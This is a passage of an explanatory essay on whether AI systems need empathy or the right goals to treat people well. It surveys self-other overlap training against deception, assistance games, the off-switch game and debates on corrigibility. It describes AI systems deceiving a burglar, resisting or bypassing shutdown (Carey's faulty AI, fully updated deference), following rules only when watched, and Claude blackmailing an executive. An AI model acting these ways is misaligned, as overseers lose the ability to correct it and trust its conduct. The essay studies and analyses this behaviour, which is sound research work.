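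The reward also has to work when the other person is out of sight. *Social drives 1* illustrates the difficulty with a spider. Genes can build a circuit that punishes the sight of a large spider, but they can't directly detect the knowledge that one is hiding nearby. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this because the reward circuit itself generalises from seeing the spider to believing it is there. In the same way, believing that a distant friend is unhappy can be unpleasant in itself.

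Approval Reward works most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. You feel good if Zoe looks pleased with what you are doing and bad if she looks disappointed. The reward then spreads to situations where you only imagine what Zoe would think. Byrnes believes this is how people come to follow social norms and take pride in following them when nobody is watching. He also thinks it explains how an 18-year-old can work towards becoming a doctor fifteen years later, because the first chemistry class already brings pride.

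Byrnes expects a different result if someone secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. The robot would want someone to notice it following the rules, and would break them whenever nobody would notice. The button's owner can reward only what they see, whereas Approval Reward in people responds to their own thoughts, such as imagining a friend's disappointment while planning to cheat. To give an AI the same drive, designers would need a reward function that responds to what the AI is thinking. Byrnes says that hardly any existing reinforcement learning system has one and that nobody yet knows how to build it.

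### How the remedy could fail

Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous in a powerful AI. It would make the AI want people to feel pleasure, and the most effective way might be to strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Byrnes thinks people mostly don't want to do such things to one another because Approval Reward counteracts Sympathy Reward. Their friends would be horrified, and they take pride in respecting what other people want. He therefore wants to build both rewards into an AI, though he admits that their combined effects are hard to predict.

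He also worries that the AI might care about the wrong beings. Humans seem to have innate detectors for faces, voices and movement, which the brain uses to judge when to treat something as a person. People reliably include family members and exclude bacteria, but they disagree about flies. An AI whose detectors were too narrow might regard humans as most humans regard bacteria, while one whose detectors were too broad might spend resources on the happiness of teddy bears. Designers could train detectors for human faces and speech with ordinary machine learning, but an AI that keeps learning may change its mind about whom to include, as people do.

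Another danger is that the AI's good behaviour might depend on a balance of power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might know that nobody could catch it. If fear of discovery were all that kept it honest, it would then have no more reason to be honest than an indifferent AI. Worse, an AI that wanted admiration could alter people's brains so that they adored it.

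On reflection, Byrnes doubts that fear of getting caught is his main motive. He would hate to be caught in a lie even if the listener didn't mind, yet he hardly minds openly disagreeing with someone who will think less of him for it. This suggests that he takes pride in being honest, not just in seeming so. People can also care how a favourite cartoon character would judge them, even though they can't manipulate a character who doesn't exist. He concludes that some such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly. His evidence is mostly introspection, and few people have ever had enough power to test this properly.

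People can also distort their own pride. A reader of the essay on alignment and human intuitions described deliberately replacing the people whose approval they imagined with an invented character. The reader then began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and hardly reacted to the deaths of loved ones. We can't tell from one person's report how common this is, but an AI that could edit its own mind could make such a replacement much more easily. Byrnes says he has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in an advanced AI.

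The two rewards might also work against each other. An AI that wanted to maximise pleasure but also to follow social norms could gradually shift the norms until they permitted whatever produced the most pleasure. Byrnes once thought this might make the approach hopeless. He now thinks that an AI that took pride in its effect on the world could notice what it was doing and object, if neither reward was too strong. He doesn't know how strong each should be. Human drives develop in a human body, at human speed and in a human society, so copying them into a machine might not produce the same character.

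### Giving a machine something to lose

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) propose starting with a vulnerable artificial agent, one that must maintain a body-like state and learns to map the states of others onto its own. For a warehouse robot, this state might combine battery charge, temperature and damage to its joints. The robot would learn, in this limited sense, what it is like for things to go badly, and could then treat a worker struggling under a heavy load as being in a condition like its own when its motors overheat.

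If the robot uses this mapping only to predict what the worker will do, it has only cognitive empathy. To give it something like affective empathy, the designers must let the worker's condition change the robot's own state or reward. Suppose the worker's strain is 10 units and the robot feels half of it. Helping uses up 4 units of the robot's well-being but removes the 5 units of strain it feels, for a net gain of 1.

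But if the robot could stop feeling the strain by driving to another aisle, at a loss of only 1 unit, it would gain 4 by leaving. The same personal distress makes a colleague avoid an anxious manager. The robot will help reliably only if leaving doesn't end the feeling, which requires the same generalisation from sight to belief as in Byrnes's spider example. Unlike Byrnes's proposal, this one also gives the machine a vulnerable state to maintain, and so a reason to protect itself. When power is short, it may compete with people for it. The robot may also have nothing of its own to map some human troubles onto, since grief, for example, has no obvious counterpart in a battery.

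### Training a model to represent others as it represents itself

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested a simpler idea on language models. They tried to increase *self-other overlap*, the degree to which a model represents itself and another in the same way, and checked whether the model became less deceptive. They cite research suggesting that empathy in people involves partly shared brain activity for oneself and others. For example, people who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than usual in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy.

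Their scenario puts the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is which. Both want to steal the expensive object. Bob asks where it is, and the model has to recommend a room. Carauleanu and colleagues count it as deception if the model sends him to the cheap object.

For training, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one pair, the first prompt says that the model intends to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself, and the second says the same about Bob. They ran the model once on each prompt and recorded its internal activity at one chosen layer. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, was the average squared difference between the two recordings:

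loss = (1/*n*) × sum over *i* of (*A*self,*i* − *A*other,*i*)²

where *A*self,*i* and *A*other,*i* are the values of the *i*th of *n* numbers in each recording. Training then adjusted a small set of added weights to bring the two closer together. Nothing in the loss mentions honesty or which room is correct. Carauleanu and colleagues repeated the training five times for each of three models and tested each result on 250 versions of the scenario, with objects and rooms that hadn't appeared in training.

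| Model and size | Deceptive answers before training | When simply asked to be honest | Deceptive answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.27% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.36% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.71% |

An earlier workshop abstract gave different figures for Mistral, from 95.2% before training to 15.9% after. The rates after training are almost the same in both versions, but the starting rates differ, so the fall is 79 points in the abstract and 56 in the other version. Mistral's starting rate seems to depend heavily on wording. Changing Bob's name to Oliver raised it to 86.4%, while changing the name, the stated aim and the verb in the question lowered it to 40.4%. A change in the test prompts could explain the gap between the two versions.

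The training did little damage to the models' general ability. On a standard test of conversation, Mistral's score barely changed, and the two larger models dropped about 0.4 to 0.5 points from scores of nearly 9. The models could also still distinguish themselves from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always identified where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time.

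The effect carried over unevenly to new situations. In a treasure hunt where the model could mislead a rival, all three models did so nearly every time before training. After training, the two larger models never did, but Mistral still did in 99.68% of cases. In an escape room, Mistral's deception rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%, and the larger models' rates fell below 7%.

### Whether less deception means more concern

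These results are evidence that changing how a model represents others can change how it treats them, but they are much weaker evidence of concern. If the model were choosing a room for itself, it would pick the one with the expensive object, because getting that object is its goal. Training makes it process a question about Bob more like a question about itself, so it names the same room to him. It can do this without giving any weight to whether Bob's life goes well.

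Honesty and concern can also lead to different actions in this scenario. Bob is a burglar, and a model that cared about the owner of the house might have a good reason to send him to the wrong room. A better test of concern would involve someone who wants something the model doesn't. A model that treated others as copies of itself might then give that person what it would like, as the hug agent does with someone who hates being touched. Helping should also require some sacrifice, which it does only nominally in the burglar scenario.

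Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on two simple simulated agents, one blue and one red. Only the blue agent has information about which of two landmarks is the goal, so the red agent follows it. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark, where it gets trapped. They then trained the blue agent to have similar internal activity whether or not the red agent was nearby, while keeping the reward for deception. They report that deception fell significantly.

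The reduced deception in this case has a simple explanation that doesn't involve care. An agent whose internal activity is the same with or without company will tend to behave as though it were alone. It will go straight to the goal, and the red agent will benefit by following it. The method may therefore have reduced deception by making the blue agent pay less attention to the red one. That would still be useful, but an agent that ignores others won't notice when they need help.

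*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), a small study, looked for a related kind of sharing in artificial networks. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. A similar pattern in a network would mean it uses some of the same machinery for itself and others. But Claude's "desperate" vector was shared in this way, and that didn't stop Claude from blackmailing the executive. Designers would still have to connect the shared machinery to a motive that favours the other person.

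### Feelings that take sides

Bloom and others who distrust empathy object that feelings favor some people over others. Byrnes's own account supports this objection. In the formula above, an enemy's suffering produces a positive reward, so the same circuit that makes people kind can make them spiteful. *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* (Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues) also reports that hostile emotions can lead people to see other groups as less than human. An AI with a faithful copy of human social drives could therefore be hostile in the strict sense, unlike an indifferent AI.

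Even towards friends, Sympathy Reward doesn't always favour helping. People can escape the unpleasantness of someone's suffering by looking away, or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant or is really doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they sometimes don't. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he compares this to litter in a park, where a person may pick up a single piece but will walk away from a dumpster's worth. Making an AI's shared feeling stronger might therefore make it less helpful. A sympathetic AI would also be easy to manipulate, because anyone who could fake distress could influence it.

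Some readers doubted that a single scale from friend to enemy could explain human behaviour. One noted that a close friend's success can be more threatening than a stranger's, and that a soldier can feel compassion for a wounded opponent while still wanting to defeat him. Byrnes suggests that people can switch quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what has their attention. If so, human sympathy is less fixed than the formula implies, and designers who copied that sympathy would have more trouble predicting whom the AI would favour.

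Designers don't have to copy it exactly, though. Byrnes suggests making *f* always positive, which would remove the rewards for spite and provocation. He sees no need for spite even in an AI that must stand up to bullies, since sympathy for their victims is reason enough. His one worry is that an AI may need some capacity for an emotion to simulate it in others, in which case removing spite could make the AI worse at understanding spiteful people.

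That change would stop the AI from enjoying anyone's suffering, but the AI could still favour people for whom *m* was larger. Designers could go further and give everyone the same *m*, so that the AI was rewarded equally for each person's apparent happiness. This would remove most of what makes sympathy a human feeling and leave something much like an ordinary goal of making everyone happy. It would also bring back the danger of the heroin drip, because the formula counts how happy people seem and leaves out what they want.

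## The view that the right goal makes feeling unnecessary

An AI that gave everyone's happiness equal weight and took account of what people want would retain very little of human sympathy. People who hold the fourth view don't regard this as a loss, because they think concern depends on an agent's goals rather than its feelings.

### Bloom's argument against shared feeling

The best-known case for doing without shared feeling is about humans. In *Against Empathy*, Bloom argues that affective empathy is too narrow to guide moral decisions. According to Kirkus Reviews, he compares it to a spotlight and claims that most people can truly empathise with only one or two others at a time. In an example from a review in The American Scholar, it is easy to feel for a baby who has fallen down a well, but hard to feel the pain of the billions of people whose lives climate change will ruin. Sharing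 a victim's pain can also make people want excessive revenge on whoever caused it.

Bloom considers cognitive empathy morally neutral, since a con man needs it as much as a therapist does. He recommends compassion guided by reason as the way to do good. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* quotes his description of compassion as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others".

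The ethicist Stephen Pope replies that Bloom uses "empathy" in an unusually narrow sense. He wonders whether anyone believes that people must feel what others feel to be good. If Pope is right, Bloom has refuted a view that few people hold, and goodness might still require some other feeling. Compassion, as Bloom describes it, includes love, which is close to the tenderness that Batson studied. Bloom's argument therefore counts against building a robot that shares people's distress, but not against one that has something like tenderness.

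Masterson objects more strongly and denies that people would, or even could, be better off without empathy. If children learn to care about others partly by sharing their feelings, an adult's compassion may have come from the empathy Bloom wants to do without. Bloom grants that empathy can do good, and that people can extend it through imagination and direct it deliberately. They might therefore be able to correct some of its bias without giving it up.

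These replies are harder to apply to machines. Even if human beings can't develop concern without feeling, a machine gets its goals from design or training, and Stockfish pursues pawns without any feeling. But the replies do show that Bloom takes concern for others for granted. A compassionate person can use reason to work out which charity saves the most lives, but reason doesn't make anyone want to save lives. Bloom can assume that his readers already want to, whereas an AI's designers have to give it that goal.

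The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold think designers should aim for something better than human morality, because people easily ignore the suffering of strangers. Price and Vold see two problems. Designers would have to tell the machine clearly what to look for, although people disagree about it. And if the designers succeeded, people might lose some freedom to decide for themselves. For example, an AI that allocated health care more fairly than humans do would reduce senior doctors' discretion.

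### A machine that has to find out what people want

Assistance games are an attempt to deal with both problems. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that the machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. In the formal version, the person and the machine receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them.

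The machine can learn people's preferences by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what someone finds rewarding from their actions. The writer Scott Alexander gives an example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). A babysitting robot has instructions to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door and screams at the robot to stay. A robot with a fixed goal would still try to leave, but one in an assistance game would conclude that she doesn't want the children to go.

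If the warehouse AI were playing an assistance game with the manager, it would still study her moods and use its understanding of her as a means to an end, but the end would be hers. It might notice that mentioning the insurer makes her sign requests she later regrets. An AI whose only goal was pallets would then mention the insurer more often, but one whose goal was to satisfy her preferences would have a reason to stop, because her signature would no longer be good evidence of what she wants.

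### The off-switch game

Russell and his colleagues used a simple game to study whether such a machine would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the warehouse AI wants to close a loading bay for a day. It thinks there is a 60% chance that closing it would be worth +10 to the manager and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. The manager knows which value is correct.

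| What the AI does | If the plan is good for her | If the plan is bad for her | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closes the bay at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes the plan and lets her decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

If the AI decides alone, the best it can get is 2. If it lets her decide, she approves the plan when it is good and stops the AI when it is bad, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The general result is:

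average of max(*U*, 0) ≥ max(average of *U*, 0)

where *U* is what the plan is worth to the person. The left side is what the AI can expect if it lets an informed and rational person decide, and the right side is the best it can expect on its own. The left side is strictly larger whenever the AI thinks that the plan could turn out either good or bad. This is the value of information again, except that the AI gets the information by leaving the decision to her.

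An AI that cares only about pallets has no such reason to wait, because being switched off would only mean fewer pallets. Russell makes the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it once it has been switched off.

The result also depends on how the AI understands the manager. If she switched it off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the AI should act at once. It has a reason to wait only if it believes that she wants certain things and chooses accordingly, so in this game theory of mind makes the AI easier to control.

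### How certainty weakens the reason to defer

The more confident the AI is that the plan is good, the less it gains by deferring to the manager. If it thinks the plan is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, deferring gains 10(1 − *p*) over acting at once. That is 4 when *p* is 0.6, 1 when it is 0.9, 0.1 when it is 0.99, and 0 when the AI is certain.

People also make mistakes. If the manager chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, then:

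value of deferring = 10(*p* − *e*)

value of acting at once = 20*p* − 10

Deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that she is less likely to be wrong than the AI. If she is wrong 10% of the time, an AI that is 60% confident should let her decide. If it is 95% confident, it expects 8.5 from deferring and 9 from acting, so it should act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, but they also find that the AI's uncertainty favors deferring while the person's mistakes favor acting.

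Sometimes the AI should override the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a mistaken AI may also override adults who are right. Designers can't prevent this just by making the AI doubt everything. An AI that is less certain than its evidence warrants makes worse decisions, and the loss grows with the number of options.

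### When the machine's model of the person is wrong

An AI in an assistance game treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence about what people want. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether this is a feature or a bug. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that it is a bug, because a faulty AI may misread the evidence. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

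In Carey's example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 to a person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has and gives the AI instructions. But there is a 10% chance that someone has made a sign error in the AI's code, so that it counts the −50 as +54. The faulty AI calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2, so it takes that action whatever the person says. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

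Adding an off switch doesn't help, since the faulty AI treats a shutdown order as bad advice. If programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey that order, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else. This yields 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty AI will bypass the switch if it can. Offering the AI a large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because then even an AI that works properly will shut itself down.

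Carey invented these figures, so they aren't evidence of how often such failures would happen, but his more general argument doesn't depend on them. He argues that people need an off switch most when their other precautions have failed, and that a guarantee that holds only if the AI's account of human preferences is correct will fail in many of those cases. He would rather depend on one small part of the system that people can check.

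An AI's model of people can be wrong even if its code has no errors. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard methods assume a much simpler relationship between preferences and behaviour than the real one. One method assumes that people always choose what is best for them, and another that they do so with some random noise. But a manager who signs a form at six on a Friday may just want to go home. Alexander writes that he spent a day writing and deleting the same article while frowning at his keyboard, which doesn't prove that he likes doing so. Someone still has to decide how the machine should interpret such behaviour, and a bad decision could lead a capable AI to pursue the wrong thing very effectively.

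### Fully updated deference

Even an AI that is uncertain what people want may prefer to stay on until it has found out. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out this objection. In its example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want red paperclips or yellow staples. It can achieve 10 if it pursues the right one and 0 if it pursues the wrong one. If it lets people shut it down, they will pursue the right one themselves, but less efficiently, and achieve 7.

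| What the AI does | Average result |
| --- | --- |
| Guesses | 5 |
| Lets people shut it down | 7 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns what people want, then pursues it | 10 |

The argument for using uncertainty to keep AI under control is that an uncertain AI does better by shutting down than by guessing. But it can do better still by resisting shutdown and asking questions first. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain.

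That becomes a problem only if the rule the AI learns by leads it to something other than people's true preferences. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks people their favourite colour, hears that it is red, and kills everyone to make red paperclips. It learns a true fact about what people want and uses it to pursue a goal they would hate.

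Russell disputed Alexander's conclusion. He thought a machine that learns what people want is real progress, just as writing a correct algorithm for square roots does more than postpone the calculation. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he said this wouldn't make an AI with the wrong rule accept being shut down. Russell also argued that an AI that starts out very uncertain and narrows its views gradually would let people switch it off.

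Part of this dispute is about what the AI can learn without people's cooperation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person at the switch is the only source of information about the goal in their game, which is a limitation. If the AI has other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide. A language model has already learned a great deal from people's writing about what they want. The better an AI already understands people, the less it gains by letting them decide, so this understanding can weaken the incentive that assistance games rely on. Designers would then depend more on having given the AI the right goal.

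### Whether understanding human values makes them easier to install

Good understanding might also make it easier to give an AI the right goal. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett separates the task of obtaining a function that measures how good any outcome is from the task of getting an AI to pursue outcomes that score highly on it. He argues that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger used to consider both tasks hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron and left out everything else he cared about.

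GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, usually did what people meant. Barnett also thought it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He considered this more than understanding, because an AI could understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gave judgements people could read and use. He concluded that the first task was easier than the three had suggested, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

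Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict people well. He said the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. Human values are complicated, so there is a lot to get into the preferences, and a model can predict those values without adopting them. He compared the progress Barnett described to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but they were never the main obstacle.

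Barnett's supporters could answer that designers no longer have to describe human values in detail, because they can tell an AI to ask GPT-4 what is good. One commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is an equally short instruction, but nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Others replied that a stranger knows little about the situation and thinks too slowly to advise a superintelligence, while a language model could be part of the AI and use everything it knows.

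That would make the advice better informed, but not necessarily safe to act on. Soares argued that the hard part is describing something that remains good when an extremely capable system pursues it as far as it can, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. If an AI searches through millions of plans for the one its built-in adviser rates highest, it may well find one the adviser has misjudged.

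Another commenter pointed out that a better understanding of the world makes all goals easier to specify, including bad ones. An AI that can represent "what the manager wants" can also represent "what the manager will sign". Both goals might earn nearly the same reward in training, so what the AI ends up wanting would depend on which one its training favours. This is a more serious problem for Barnett's optimism than the mere possibility that an AI might know human values without caring about them, because it shows how ordinary training could produce such an AI.

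Some people thought Yudkowsky was too sure that GPT-4 merely predicts preferences, and one commenter asked what evidence about its motives could justify that confidence. Training a model to flatter people less may change what it wants, or it may change only its behaviour. A year later, Barnett restated his main point as a claim about behaviour. He said that language models usually carry out instructions as people intend, without the disastrous literalism of older thought experiments. That is good evidence that these models are not like the enchanted broom, but an indifferent AI that gains from pleasing its users would behave the same way.

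More recent work supports part of Barnett's case. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has noted a difference between the two. Natural selection couldn't make early animals want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn concepts such as human welfare in pretraining, so later training can use them. This makes it easier to give a model the right goal, but training must still connect the concept to what the model wants.

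Carlsmith also doubts that an AI must want exactly what people want to be safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he notes that image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would make, yet can be reliable enough to use. An AI with strange motives might be reliable enough too. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop an AI smarter than people from seeking power over them.

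### Curiosity about people as a final goal

An AI could also value understanding people for its own sake. When Elon Musk launched the company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He expected that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would favour humanity because, he said, humanity is "much more interesting than not-humanity". Such an AI would have a reason to study people even after it no longer needed them.

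Alexander opposed the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). An AI could be interested in people without caring about their welfare. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating and breed them with deformities to see which genes are responsible. If the warehouse AI wanted above all to understand the manager's fear of forklifts, it might stage an accident and watch what she did. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that a curious AI might want to know the effects of different methods of torture.

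Curiosity might not even protect most people's lives. If each extra person the AI studied taught it half as much as the one before, ten people would teach it 99.9% of what it could learn from any number of people. Real people differ more than that, so it would probably want a larger sample, but perhaps not all eight billion. Its interest could also fade as it learned more.

The LessWrong post also argues that making an AI maximally curious would be about as hard as giving it good values. If so, developers might as well aim for good values. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about xAI's model Grok in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. After xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that changing the instructions didn't fix the problem,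 which lay deeper in the model. The case shows that a developer can ask for honest inquiry and get something very different, though it was a failure of written instructions rather than a test of curiosity as a final goal.

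## Whether understanding people works without feeling

The four views first differ on whether an AI needs feelings to understand people. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker predicts people well without feeling anything. Pearce thought that a mind that had never felt pain would not know everything about it.

Both could be right, because understanding someone can work by one standard and fail by another. The warehouse AI *predicts* the manager if it knows she will refuse a request on Friday afternoon. To *deal with her successfully*, it must also notice what it still needs to know about her, find that out and act on it. Even then, it may not give her *what she wants from being understood*. Sometimes she just wants her problem solved, but sometimes she wants to know that somebody cares how she is. An AI without feelings might get her signature every time and still leave her thinking that nobody at work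 understands her.

### People who read others but share little of what they feel

*Dissecting empathy*, a 2013 study, describes psychopathy as a disorder marked by a lack of empathy, shallow emotion and the manipulation of others for gain. Psychologists often contrast it with autism. In the simplest version, people with psychopathy can tell what others feel but don't share it, while autistic people share others' feelings but find it harder to work out what others think. If that is right, understanding people and sharing their feelings don't depend entirely on each other, since either ability can be weak while the other is intact.

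*Dissecting empathy* used tasks to measure how much 110 adults aged 18 to 33 shared others' feelings and how well they took others' perspective. The adults also rated their own psychopathic and autistic traits. Those with more psychopathic traits shared others' feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective. Those with more autistic traits showed the opposite pattern. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared autistic boys with boys who had psychopathic tendencies, and also reported different kinds of empathy deficit in the two groups.

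Later work has complicated this picture without overturning it. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review from 2024, notes that the 110 adults also shared others' feelings less if they had alexithymic traits (difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions), whatever their level of psychopathic traits. Someone may therefore share others' feelings less because he has trouble identifying his own, rather than because he is callous. The review also describes a study of about 210 men, roughly half of them prisoners, in which autistic and psychopathic traits were unrelated in both groups.

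Most studies find that people with psychopathy have an intact theory of mind, which is puzzling given how they treat others. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) explain this in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* by proposing that psychopathic offenders can take someone's perspective deliberately but do so less automatically. A common test of automatic perspective-taking, described in *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, shows a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. Participants say how many dots they see themselves. Most people are slower when the figure sees a different number, because they can't help registering what the figure sees, but psychopathic offenders slow down less.

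Suppose a forklift driver with psychopathy leaves his machine across a doorway. If asked, he could say exactly how the colleague behind it will react, but he may not think about it otherwise. An ordinary test of theory of mind would miss this problem because he is always asked. The result shows that people can have an ability to understand others and use it less than most people do. It doesn't show that a lack of feeling causes the lapse, because the dots in the experiment have no emotional content.

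Other researchers have asked people to imagine someone else's pain, which normally elicits empathy and concern. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored high on a standard psychopathy checklist, and found that the exercise didn't evoke empathy in those with psychopathy. The difficulty may be specific to other people's pain. In *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* (2024), 100 female students looked at pictures of injuries and imagined either themselves or someone else being hurt. More callous students had a weaker brain response of a kind that reflects sustained attention to things that matter to the viewer, but only when they imagined another person.

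People can also reach the same answers in different ways. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a 2021 review, describes two studies in which people with psychopathy or similar traits judged others' emotions as well as other people did but had unusual brain activity while doing so. In one, adolescents with conduct problems and callous traits had a weaker response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, while looking at and judging a cartoon. The researchers measured the looking and judging together, so we can't tell whether the cartoons moved these adolescents less or they worked out the answers differently. Results across the field are mixed, and describing psychopathy as normal cognitive empathy without affective empathy oversimplifies it.

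### What psychopathy can show about machines

People with psychopathy are poor evidence about a mind with no feelings, because they do have feelings. The callous students responded normally to their own imagined injuries. A man with psychopathy who sees that someone is afraid may be drawing on his memories of being afraid, even if the other person's fear doesn't move him. The human evidence therefore suggests that people can recognise a feeling without sharing it at that moment, but it doesn't show that a mind that had never felt anything could do the same.

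A language model may have no emotional system, but it can compensate by drawing on an enormous written record of how people feel and what they do about it. Similarly, someone who has never been seasick can learn from sailors that seasickness is worse below deck and better with one's eyes on the horizon, and can then predict which passengers will come up on deck. He will do less well with an experience that nobody has described, because he has to extrapolate, whereas someone who has had the experience can remember it. If feeling helps with prediction at all, it should help most in such cases.

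Another reason to be careful with the argument that an AI with only cognitive empathy would be like a sociopath is that the AI needn't have the same motives. People with psychopathy manipulate others for their own gain, but a machine wouldn't want money or status just because it lacked feelings.

Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent, is clearer evidence that prediction can work without feeling. It did much better than the average human player, and nobody has suggested that anything in it is an emotion. But it played a version of Diplomacy without messages, where players only make moves on a board, so a player's fear matters only through what it makes her do with her armies.

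### How well language models predict others

Language models are a less clear test than Diplodocus because some may have internal states that work a little like emotions, as Claude's emotion vectors suggest. A model's success at understanding people may therefore involve something like feeling. The tests below measure how well these systems understand others but don't establish how they do it.

For decades, psychologists have tested theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. A character puts an object in one place, someone moves it while he is away, and the child taking the test has to say where he will look. Language models do well on such stories, but the stories may have been in their training data. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the resulting dispute. GPT-4 matched people on a collection of published tests. On questions that other researchers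 wrote from scratch, it scored about 10 percentage points lower than people. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes that removed the false belief, such as making a mislabelled bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5's answers often didn't reflect the change in what the character believed.

Ullman concluded that these models probably didn't have a theory of mind. Other researchers found that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets someone see. The models had apparently had trouble with transparency rather than with belief. This is a good defence of their grasp of belief, but it doesn't make their predictions more reliable. An AI that doesn't realise the manager can see through a glass door will be wrong about what she knows, even if it understands belief.

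Games are harder to pass from memory. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models in two games. In one, the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's habits and accounted for the employee adapting to its own. Over 150 rounds, people averaged a payoff of 0.55 a round and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, averaged 0.53. The difference was not significant.

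Two other models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, averaged only 0.37 and 0.36 when the researchers just asked for a choice. They shirked in at least 95% of rounds, which made them easy to predict. When the researchers had them predict the employer's move before choosing their own, their averages rose to 0.56 and 0.50. Like the offenders in Drayton and colleagues' study, these models seemed to have an ability they didn't use until a task required it.

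However, the predictions were often poor. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek no better, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash worse. All three still earned more than before. For DeepSeek and Gemini, the improvement can hardly have come from knowing what the employer would do. A simpler explanation is that making a prediction each round led them to vary their choices, which made them harder to exploit even if they didn't understand the employer. Across all the groups, including the human one, those that switched between working and shirking more often also earned more (*r* = 0.74).

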